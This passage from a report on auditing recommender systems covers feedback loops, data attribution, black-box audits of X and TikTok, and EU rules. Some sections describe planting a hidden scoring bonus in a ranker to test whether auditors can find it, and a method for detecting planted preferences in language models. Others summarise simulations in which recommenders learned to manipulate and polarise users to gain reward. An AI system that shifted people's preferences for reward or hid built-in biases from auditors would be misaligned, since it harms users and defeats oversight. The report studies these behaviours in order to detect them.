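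3. They go through the unfinished views of body-image videos and mark each as finished with probability (p′ − p) / (1 − p). For p = 0.10, this changes 3.4 per cent of them. They train a second ranker on the altered log.
4. They train other rankers without a bonus, to catch auditors who report a hidden preference every time.
5. Each auditor gets one kind of access and must name the theme and estimate δ, or report that there is no bonus.

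| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Code | Read the network's design, the training procedure and the score weights |
| Parameters | Run the ranker, compute gradients, patch units, train an autoencoder |
| Queries | Submit user histories and videos, and receive scores |
| Queries and the unaltered part of the log | Compare predictions with what users really did |

Auditors who see only the code should fail, because the bonus is in the parameters. If they succeed, the researchers have left a clue in the files.

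Auditors with query access could adapt a technique from *Distill to Detect* (2026) for finding a planted preference in a language model. An automated auditor asks many very short questions, such as "Name something you like", each in a new conversation, and looks for answers that come up far more often than chance. For a ranker, each question would be a new artificial user with a short history, and the auditor would count which themes reach the top. But some themes are more popular than others anyway, so this would show that body-image videos score highly, but not whether users' tastes explain it. Auditors with only the parameters would have the same difficulty.

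The researchers can compare the ranker's predictions with the unaltered log. When the ranker predicts a 0.13 chance that a user will finish a video, users finish it 10 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 views, the standard error of that percentage is about 0.9 points, so a gap of 3 points would stand out. This check needs no access to the network's internals, and any internal method should have to beat it. It depends on the theme labels, so the researchers should repeat the test without them. An autoencoder might then be useful.

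The researchers would score whether the auditor names the right theme (a random guess succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time), how far the estimate of δ is from 0.3, and how often the auditor reports a bonus in a clean ranker. They should also check that the planted ranker is still accurate on other themes, since Wang, Bau and Wallace found that some training methods damage a model's general abilities and that this damage can change what auditors find. They should plant the bonus in several ways, for example by adding it to the training loss instead of altering the log.

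The test would need many rankers. With 20 rankers for each kind of access, a success rate of 50 per cent would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 100, the standard error would still be 5 points, about as large as the gain from relevance patching that Zhong and colleagues found when the models gave no explanations and the auditor saw ten decisions.

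## Harm that comes from feedback and training data

An auditor with access to every parameter of a recommender could still miss the cause of a harmful feed, because the cause may lie in the training data. Earlier recommendations determined what users could click on, so the data can misrepresent what users like even if the model fits them perfectly.

### Two themes with the same click rate

Suppose a group of teenagers would click on 10 per cent of videos about extreme dieting and 10 per cent of videos about cooking. The model starts with estimates of 10 per cent for dieting and 9.5 per cent for cooking, and always shows the theme with the higher estimate. Each showing of a video to a user is an impression. After 1,000 impressions, the position is as follows:

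| | Dieting | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| True click rate | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate at the start | 10% | 9.5% |
| Impressions | 1,000 | 0 |
| Clicks | 100 | 0 |
| Estimate afterwards | 10% | 9.5% |

The teenagers like both themes equally but see only dieting. The training loss measures errors on logged impressions, and the log contains none for cooking, so the model's estimate for cooking adds nothing to the loss, whether it is 9.5 per cent or 2 per cent. An engineer who compares the model's predictions with the log will find no error.

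In a real run, chance would move the dieting estimate up and down, and a stretch with few clicks could take it below 9.5 per cent. The system would then switch to cooking and collect no new data on dieting. If the system overestimates a theme, it shows the theme and the clicks correct the estimate, but an underestimate can last indefinitely because the system may not show the theme again.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items at random. If one impression in twenty goes to cooking, 1,000 impressions include 50 for cooking, and a click rate measured on 50 impressions has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point takes 3,600 cooking impressions, or 72,000 impressions in all. Steering against popularity bias, as PopSteer does, may help in a similar way by putting neglected items into the next log.

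*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) separates two effects that people often confuse. In a filter bubble, the system selects limited content, as in the example, while in an echo chamber the user's own interest changes after repeated exposure. If dieting videos made the teenagers more interested in dieting, their true click rate might rise to 12 per cent, and ranking dieting first would then be correct. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) reports a theoretical finding from Google DeepMind that random exploration with a large pool of candidates slows this degeneration.

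### A bedtime campaign that raised late-night use

An experiment on a live platform suggests that a recommender can underestimate users' interest in a theme until it is forced to show more of that theme. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video apps. Like X, the app ranks items by a weighted combination of predicted reactions. In spring 2022, it ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the system added a constant to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one of them had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

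In the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared.

Luo and colleagues argue that the app had shown some users too little celebrity content, so it had little evidence of who liked it. The campaign produced that evidence, and later updates of the recommender used it. In the following eight weeks, games rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of recommended videos. Anime and sports also rose, while books, cars and news fell. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. Users had probably not just grown fonder of the app, because viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't rank, did not change.

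Random assignment makes it credible that the campaign caused the extra use. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because the researchers inferred the model's updates from the feeds. Celebrity entertainment gained only about one recommended video in 8,500 after the campaign, which does not obviously explain the rise in late-night use. Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but they cannot fully exclude a direct effect of the videos on users. They expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates fit this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

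The effect is also surprisingly large for a video of under thirty seconds. Only 18.5 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others. If the reminders account for the whole difference in late-night use, they raised it by 93 per cent among the people who received one because of the boost.

If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the extra late-night use in June came from training records made in early May. An auditor who read the code in June would have found no active boost.

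### Systems that gain by changing their users

The bedtime campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has raised a separate worry, that reinforcement learning may teach a recommender to change its users because changed users bring more reward. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 tested this possibility on simulated users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by changing who uses the service and what they like until they are easier to predict. They call the incentive to make these changes hidden if the training method would not lead the system to act on it.

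One of their tests was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point in the next one. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training nearly all agents did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although the rewards were the same. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to earn more over time, so selection kept them.

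Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users return less often if the top article doesn't interest them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically ended up with a single type of user. Moving each model between separate copies of the environment, so it could not benefit from changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news service.

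Companies may create a similar incentive when they test several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the highest engagement after some weeks. Krueger and colleagues did not study this practice. If it favours versions that change users, that incentive would not appear in the training loss, which covers only click prediction.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences. This definition compares two training runs, so nobody can check whether a recommender meets it by inspecting one trained model.

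"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" simulates a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Seeing right-wing posts makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones. The recommender used Q-learning, a method that learns how much total reward to expect from each action. With left-wing users, it first tried centrist and left-wing posts to identify the user's politics. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on, and spent the second half of the session on left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users could not be polarised in this simulation, so the recommender showed them what they liked.

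A much simpler rule earned about as much reward. It chose sources at random for ten posts, then always chose the one with the best click rate so far. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary for a good result, but repeated training runs converged on it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect the changes a recommender would cause in users' preferences before a company launches it. They simulated users whose preferences shift in response to what they see, and made users with certain preferences more predictable. They scored the items each user chose by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

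| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next reaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises total engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises engagement plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised total engagement got the most, but from items that the same users would not have valued at the start. Adding the other two scores to its training objective largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few platforms would accept willingly.

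An operator cannot observe users' real preferences, so the team also trained a model of users on 7,500 logged sequences of choices. The model overestimated the combined score of the recommender that maximised total engagement (8.91, against a true value of 6.33), but still ranked it below the corrected one. Logs might be good enough to compare candidate recommenders even when they understate the harm. However, the method assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, and a random feed is a debatable standard of what is natural.

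In all three studies, the researchers designed the setup so that recommendations could change users. The results show that a recommender can learn to change users through training, but they don't show how easily recommendations change real people.

### Language models as simulated users

Newer simulations use language models to play the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives these simulated users personas and memories, then repeatedly exposes them to both traditional recommenders and newer ones that generate recommendations the way a language model generates text. It measures how diverse the items users see are and how much the recommender comes to rely on a few of its internal item codes. It cites an earlier simulation in which repeated retraining amplified popularity bias in LightGCN, a recommender that works on the graph of users and items.

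*EchoTrace* (2026) lets researchers set the strength of the feedback loop. In each simulated period, a fraction α of the training data consists of recommended items, and the rest consists of the user's real interactions. With α = 0.3, a user with 20 interactions gets 6 recommended ones and 14 real ones. Running the same recommender with several values of α would show how much of a harmful pattern depends on the loop, and locating a behaviour requires this kind of controlled change.

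*Mirroring Users* (2025) gives two reasons for caution about simulated users. Language models rely too heavily on what they learned from text unless they are trained further on real feedback, and logs record what users did but not why. A simulated teenager may therefore act more like written descriptions of teenagers than like real ones.

Some designers openly set out to change users' behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a music and podcast recommender that combines a prediction of whether a user will briefly try an item with a forecast of how strong a listening habit will follow. The incentive to build habits is written into the objective, so anyone who can read the objective can find it. Reinforcement learning is not yet the default, though, and *RecoMind* describes switching an existing system to it as costly and risky.

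### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

If the cause is in the data, an engineer will want to know which records are responsible. Data attribution answers this by estimating how a model would change if a particular training example were missing. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that retraining without each example in turn would answer the question directly but is usually too expensive. Influence functions estimate the answer from the trained model:

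change in loss on a test case ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the example to remove, n is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, which measures how the gradient changes with the parameters.

In the dieting example, suppose the model's only parameter for the theme is its click estimate, trained with the loss ½(estimate − click)², so H is 1. The estimated effect of removing one of the 100 clicks is (1/1,000) × (0.10 − 1) = −0.0009, which lowers the click estimate to 0.0991. Retraining without that click gives 99/999, which also rounds to 0.0991.

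Removing six clicks would take the estimate below 9.5 per cent and switch the whole feed to cooking. Any six would do, so no particular clicks are responsible. No record influences the cooking estimate, because that estimate is wrong for lack of records. The calculation also keeps the rest of the log fixed, but in a live system, removing six early clicks would have changed which videos users saw next, and so the later log.

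Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian with a method called TracIn. Each training step moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the example in use. If the test case has a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) and the example (0.2, −0.1), their dot product is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. With a step size of 0.01, training on the example lowers the test loss by about 0.0005. TracIn adds up these effects over saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

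score(z) = Σ step size × ∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z)

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) defines the same score for any function of the parameters, so an investigator could trace the average prediction for dieting videos instead of a loss.

Researchers have used influence functions in recommenders since at least 2018, when *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* applied them to models that represent users and items as embeddings. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) uses them where feedback arrives late, such as a purchase days after a click. It also mentions a system that corrects bias by weighting training samples by their influence.

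### Cost and instability

Attribution takes a lot of computation on the logs of large platforms. The dataset in *Cascading Relevance-driven Recommendation Network for CTR Prediction in Trigger-Introduced Recommendation* (2026) covers two months of one scrolling page in the shopping app Tmall and has about 450 million samples. Removing each sample in turn and retraining the model would take about 51,000 years if each run took an hour. Even for the small Phoenix ranking transformer, which has roughly 750,000 parameters, the Hessian would have some 560 billion entries. Practical methods approximate the Hessian's effect, but *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* says that this approximation is still infeasible on large datasets.

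Checkpoint tracing needs a gradient for every record at every checkpoint. The app that Luo and colleagues studied has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, which suggests about 160 billion impressions a day. Computing that many gradients takes roughly as much computation as another pass of training. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. For a feed whose posts go out of date within days, using only the last checkpoint would miss much of how the model reached its present state.

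The estimates can also be wrong. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate in small image networks, often wrong in deep, wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large image dataset. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined those experiments because the reason for the fragility was still unclear. These tests did not include recommenders.

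Later methods are better, but the doubt remains. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that the simplifications in TRAK, a faster method, can add substantial error. TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from those with little influence, unless it compresses the gradients too much. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) proposes reporting a guaranteed range for each example's influence instead of a single number, which would suit an audit better.

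*MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a method that computes the influence of training data exactly for one training run, if the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed. The calculation also requires training to be smooth, so the result depends on the training recipe. To use such a method on a live recommender, an operator would have to keep far more than the final parameters.

### What a snapshot shows, and which logs to keep

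An auditor with a single copy of the model can get its prediction for any history and video, and test which internal features affect that prediction. The auditor may also find signs of missing data, such as an embedding that has barely changed from its starting value, if the operator kept the starting values.

A copy of the model does not show how users came to have the tastes it predicts. Suppose teenagers on one platform clicked on 12 per cent of dieting videos from the start, while teenagers on another began at 10 per cent and reached 12 per cent after months of exposure. The two models could have identical parameters, even though only the second platform changed its users' tastes. Whether a platform changes tastes in this way is central to rabbit holes, which the European Commission has examined in its case against TikTok.

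| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Does a theme rank low only because the system has little data on it? | Scores of videos that the system considered but didn't show, and the probability of showing each |
| What do users like when the system does not choose? | A small share of randomly chosen impressions, marked as random |
| Has the feed changed users' tastes? | Comparable groups of users, assigned at random to different recommenders for months |
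| Which training records shaped the behaviour? | Dated checkpoints, the state of the training procedure and the order of the data |
| Did a temporary setting start it? | A dated history of score weights, boosts and experiment groups |

The comparison groups need to stay separate long enough for lasting effects to show. Luo and colleagues followed users for nine weeks, and a one-week test would have missed that late-night use persisted. Keeping the groups separate is hard because the recommender learns from everyone's data. If the boosted users' reactions also changed the other users' feeds, the experiment underestimated the effect.

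Random impressions would be practical at that scale. One in every thousand would give about 160 million a day, enough to measure click rates for some 44,000 combinations of theme and user group with a standard error of about half a percentage point. But random sampling would also expose some users to the content suspected of causing harm. For extreme dieting or self-harm, an operator should therefore exclude teenagers from the sample and accept a less precise estimate.

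## What audits from outside the platform can establish

Operators rarely share records like these, so most outside researchers rely on black-box audits, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. The main difficulty is that a feed also reflects its user's choices. Someone who sees mostly angry political posts may have followed angry accounts, and the recommender may have added nothing. An audit therefore has to hold the user's choices fixed while varying something else.

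### Four designs

| Design | What stays fixed | What changes | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | The rules by which the accounts behave | One action or profile detail | How the system responds to it |
| Donated feeds | The person and the accounts they follow | Ranked or chronological feed | What ranking and the choice of candidates do together |
| Reordering in the browser | The posts the platform selected | Their order, which the researchers set | What the order does to users |
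| Experiments run with the platform | The mix of users, through random assignment | A setting inside the system | What that setting does to feeds and users |

Automated accounts, also called sock puppets, give researchers the most control, but they may not behave like people. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) had each automated Twitter account start by following one news source, with the sources chosen from across the political spectrum. After five months, that first source strongly affected what an account saw, and they found no evidence that platform bias explained the differences.

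Donated feeds come from real people, who usually install a browser extension that copies what they see. A similar extension can reorder a live feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down on X, which affected users' hostility towards the other party. Because the researchers chose the order, the experiment measured how such posts affect readers, but not whether X's own system favours them. Experiments run with the platform, like the Chinese bedtime campaign, allow the firmest attribution, but the company decides which settings anyone can test.

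### What users choose and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected feeds from 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while an overlay hid them. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without learning which feed each came from.

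The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
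| Reader wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds controls for whom people follow. People might still enjoy the angrier tweets from the accounts they chose, so it was useful to ask them what they wanted. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform, so what keeps people there can differ from what they say they want.

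Milli and colleagues also rebuilt each feed from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem. Each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results.

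### Switching the algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. In another experiment, they showed some Facebook users less content from like-minded sources and again detected no effect on attitudes.

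Gauthier and colleagues point out that removing an algorithm may not undo the effects it has already had. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They needed no help from X, because any user could choose between the two feeds.

Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed before, those who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party identification or hostility between parties, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

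The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to ranking than for people who had not (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure, which could account for part of the asymmetry. If the explanation is right, a chronological feed reflects past ranking as well as the user's choices, so comparing it with a ranked feed will miss any influence the ranking had on whom the user follows.

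### AI agents on X

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using new accounts that almost never followed anyone after the first day. Language-model agents ran the accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home and political type. GPT-4o read every post alongside the persona's description and chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

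Each account had eight sessions of about ten minutes a day, half on the ranked For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The paper's abstract gives 1,120 accounts, or 80 per persona, but according to its appendix, many failed verification and only 826 ran. They were active for a median of 12 days and recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

The researchers measured amplification as

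amplification = (share of posts in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

Political posts made up 38.0 per cent of the Following feed. They were amplified by 14.2 per cent, which corresponds to about 43.4 per cent of the For You feed. The table gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets. A post counts as polarising if it sets groups against each other in a moral conflict.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
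|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% (13.1 to 24.5) | +8.7% (2.1 to 17.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% (11.5 to 34.2) | +24.5% (16.2 to 37.2) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% (−10.9 to 8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% (50.4 to 109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to 12.0) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% (26.6 to 46.6) | +25.8% (14.7 to 43.1) |
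| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% (−12.8 to −9.0) | +38.4% (30.3 to 46.8) |

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but in absolute terms they rose from about 3.9 to 5.4 posts in a hundred. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning. Such intervals tend to be too narrow with so few personas.

### Is right-leaning content lifted for everyone?

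Right-leaning posts gained about as much among left-leaning accounts as among right-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues take this as consistent with a "level effect", in which X promotes right-leaning content to all users instead of matching posts to each user's politics. There are several reasons to be careful with this inference.

Similar percentage increases can hide very different changes in a feed. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 5 per cent of the Following feed for left-leaning accounts and 30 per cent for right-leaning ones. An increase of 22.3 per cent then adds about 1 post in a hundred for the left, while 24.5 per cent adds about 7 for the right, a gap that looks much more like personalisation than the percentages do. Gauthier and colleagues found an unequal rise among real users. Between chronological and ranked feeds, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4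 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and Independents. Their study, which used a different method in a different year, therefore supports the finding that the share rises for both sides, but not that it rises uniformly.

The two feeds also draw on different posts. For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and the researchers acknowledge that their ratio reflects this as well as the ranking. The Following feed also depends on X's suggestions, because the agents chose whom to follow from its page of suggested accounts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) examined only accounts that participants already followed and found a pattern closer to personalisation. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified far-left accounts by 21.8 per cent (5.0 to 42.6). Its effect on right-leaning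 accounts was −11.2 per cent (−32.8 to 12.4), which may be no effect.

Strangers' posts are probably not the whole explanation either. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, also restricted their analysis to posts from followed accounts. They collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. X amplified posts about tradition, security and obeying rules and demoted posts about caring for others. These values are not party positions, but the result suggests that selection among followed accounts can also tilt a feed.

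Their study, which prompted Bier's comments on the reply predictor, offers a rival mechanism. Participants' own values had average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 with the values in posts they liked or reposted. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and the network may then learn to show them more. If so, personalisation would show left-leaning users right-leaning posts because they argue with them. The evidence is thin, since the analysis covers 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those were replies if the share was 6.8 per cent. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

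The agents could have set off something similar. They opened the replies under 57.1 per cent of posts and liked only 5.8 per cent, so X may have learned little about which side they were on. But the amplification of right-leaning posts was 29.8 per cent (17.4 to 43.0) on each account's first day, and it fell to 24.2 per cent over the first week. The accounts' own accumulated reactions therefore cannot be the main cause, though what X's network had learned from other people's replies could be.

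Popularity is a simpler possible explanation for the extra right-leaning posts. In the 2023 experiment, posts in the ranked feeds had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. If right-leaning posts drew more reactions in the weeks after Trump's victory, a system that favours posts with many likes would rank them higher for everyone without representing politics. The agents' results are only weak evidence against this. Left-leaning accounts saw fewer posts from widely followed authors in For You and still saw more right-leaning posts, but a post can be popular even if its author is not widely followed. Comparing posts of different leanings that had received equal numbers of reactions would be a better test.

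### Rabbit holes on short-video apps

The evidence on rabbit holes has changed before. Early audits of YouTube found that following its recommendations led to more extreme videos, according to *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). Later studies, which Milli and colleagues summarise, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through links on other sites and their own subscriptions, not only through recommendations. Many of these viewers had probably been looking for such channels.

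Choice is harder to separate from recommendation on TikTok, because watching a video is itself a signal. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation with more than 100 automated accounts, which found that watch time is central to what TikTok recommends. It also cites research showing that TikTok can amplify content matching an account's interests within about 200 videos.

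Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared scrolling with searching. They used accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with declared ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos. In some sessions the accounts only scrolled, and in others they scrolled, searched for harmful keywords and scrolled again. Between 35 and 56 per cent of the search results were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, this was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate under scrolling. The increase was temporary, so the searches did not start a rabbit hole.

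The scrolling results are less reassuring, since 48.6 per cent of the videos shown to 19-year-olds in Italy were harmful even without any search. This figure depends heavily on labels that a language model assigned to a tenth of the videos. The model's agreement with native speakers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparisons between search and scrolling are more reliable than the rates themselves because the same model labelled both. The model may be more accurate in one language than in another, which makes comparisons between countries less reliable.

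*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating a single cause by cloning accounts. One account searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos, watching only those on the topic. The researchers replayed its scrolling history to TikTok from new accounts, and TikTok treated the copies like the original. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped videos on the topic while others marked them "Not Interested". In the final 200, half of the copies went back to watching the topic. The team ran the experiment five times per topic.

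Skipping videos and marking them "Not Interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. When accounts resumed watching the topic, it took over many of their feeds again, compared with copies that kept signalling disinterest. This happened less often with sports betting than with cooking or fitness, so the pattern does not reflect a special pull of harmful themes, at least among these three. Because the accounts had to watch the topic again first, the result shows how quickly TikTok responds to renewed interest, not that it pushes unwilling users back.

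Audits disagree about the effect of an account's age. The youth-safety paper cites an experiment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds saw harmful content more often and sooner than older accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* cites an experiment that found no difference between young and adult accounts on TikTok. Saffari and Pierri found age differences in France and Sweden when accounts scrolled, but searching evened them out. The disagreements may come from changes to the app between studies. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, cites a 2025 study by Mosnar and colleagues whose title refers to "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings" in audits of the platform.

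### How far paired accounts narrow the causes

These audits can establish that a system has an effect and roughly how large it is, but Li and Gao note that neither audits nor field experiments can intervene on a single component inside the algorithm. Several components could each produce the lift in right-leaning posts, just as several learned objectives can fit the same log.

| Possible cause | Test from outside | What the test leaves open |
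|---|---|---|
| More right-leaning posts from strangers | Compare only posts by followed accounts in both feeds | Whether retrieval or ranking favours the strangers' posts |
| Replies to opposing posts | Clone an account, then have one copy reply to opposing posts and the other ignore them | Whether the reply score weight or the reply prediction is too high |
| The user's age, gender or location | Create accounts that differ only in that detail | Which component uses the detail |
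| A preference for popular posts | Compare posts with equal numbers of reactions | Whether a rule or the network prefers them |
| A direct bonus for right-leaning posts | None that excludes every other cause | Whether an engineer wrote it or the network learned it |

Paired accounts work well for finding which input triggers a behaviour, but how cleanly they isolate it depends on what the pair shares. In the agent audit, accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but saw different posts, so their histories diverged. The measured effect of declared age therefore includes everything that followed from the first few different posts. Cloned accounts share a history until one of them acts differently, which separates the effect of that action from the effect of earlier history.

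Chance is also a serious problem. Morosini and colleagues gave some copies of each persona a different age, gender or location from the rest. Averaged over personas, only two of 18 effects were significant, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. In one of the two, accounts with an older declared age saw a larger increase in toxic posts, by 0.80 percentage points (0.02 to 1.58). With an interval that wide, the audit would reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 points or more, nearly as large as the average increase in toxic posts (1.15 points). A null result from this design therefore does not rule out sizeable effects.

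Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that these details have no effect on any persona. The system probably responds to the details in different directions for different users, but the audit cannot identify which of the 26 effects are real.

Even a perfectly matched pair of accounts can't show what happens inside the system. If an account that replies to opposing posts gets more of them than its clone, the replies caused the difference. X could have produced it with a reply weight of 5 and a high predicted chance of a reply, or with a weight of 20 and a quarter of that prediction. The published weights help distinguish these two cases if X really uses them, but the predictions for a live feed exist only on X's servers.

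## What regulators must prove and what auditors can check

Researchers outside a platform can show that a feed reacts to what a user watches, but they usually cannot show which part of the system causes it to react. That evidence is often enough for a regulator to act. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommenders, so the European Commission can find a company in breach without knowing whether a score weight, a parameter or the training data is responsible. The Commission needs to know more about the cause when it tells the company what to change.

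### The duties on recommenders

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). Five of its articles matter most for recommenders.

- Article 27 covers all online platforms. They must describe the main parameters of their recommender in plain language and let users switch between versions where several exist. "Parameters" here means the criteria that count most, such as viewing time, not the numbers inside a network.
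- Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of systemic risks, and another before the company launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include "actual or foreseeable" harm to minors and to mental health. The company must consider how the design of its recommender influences them.
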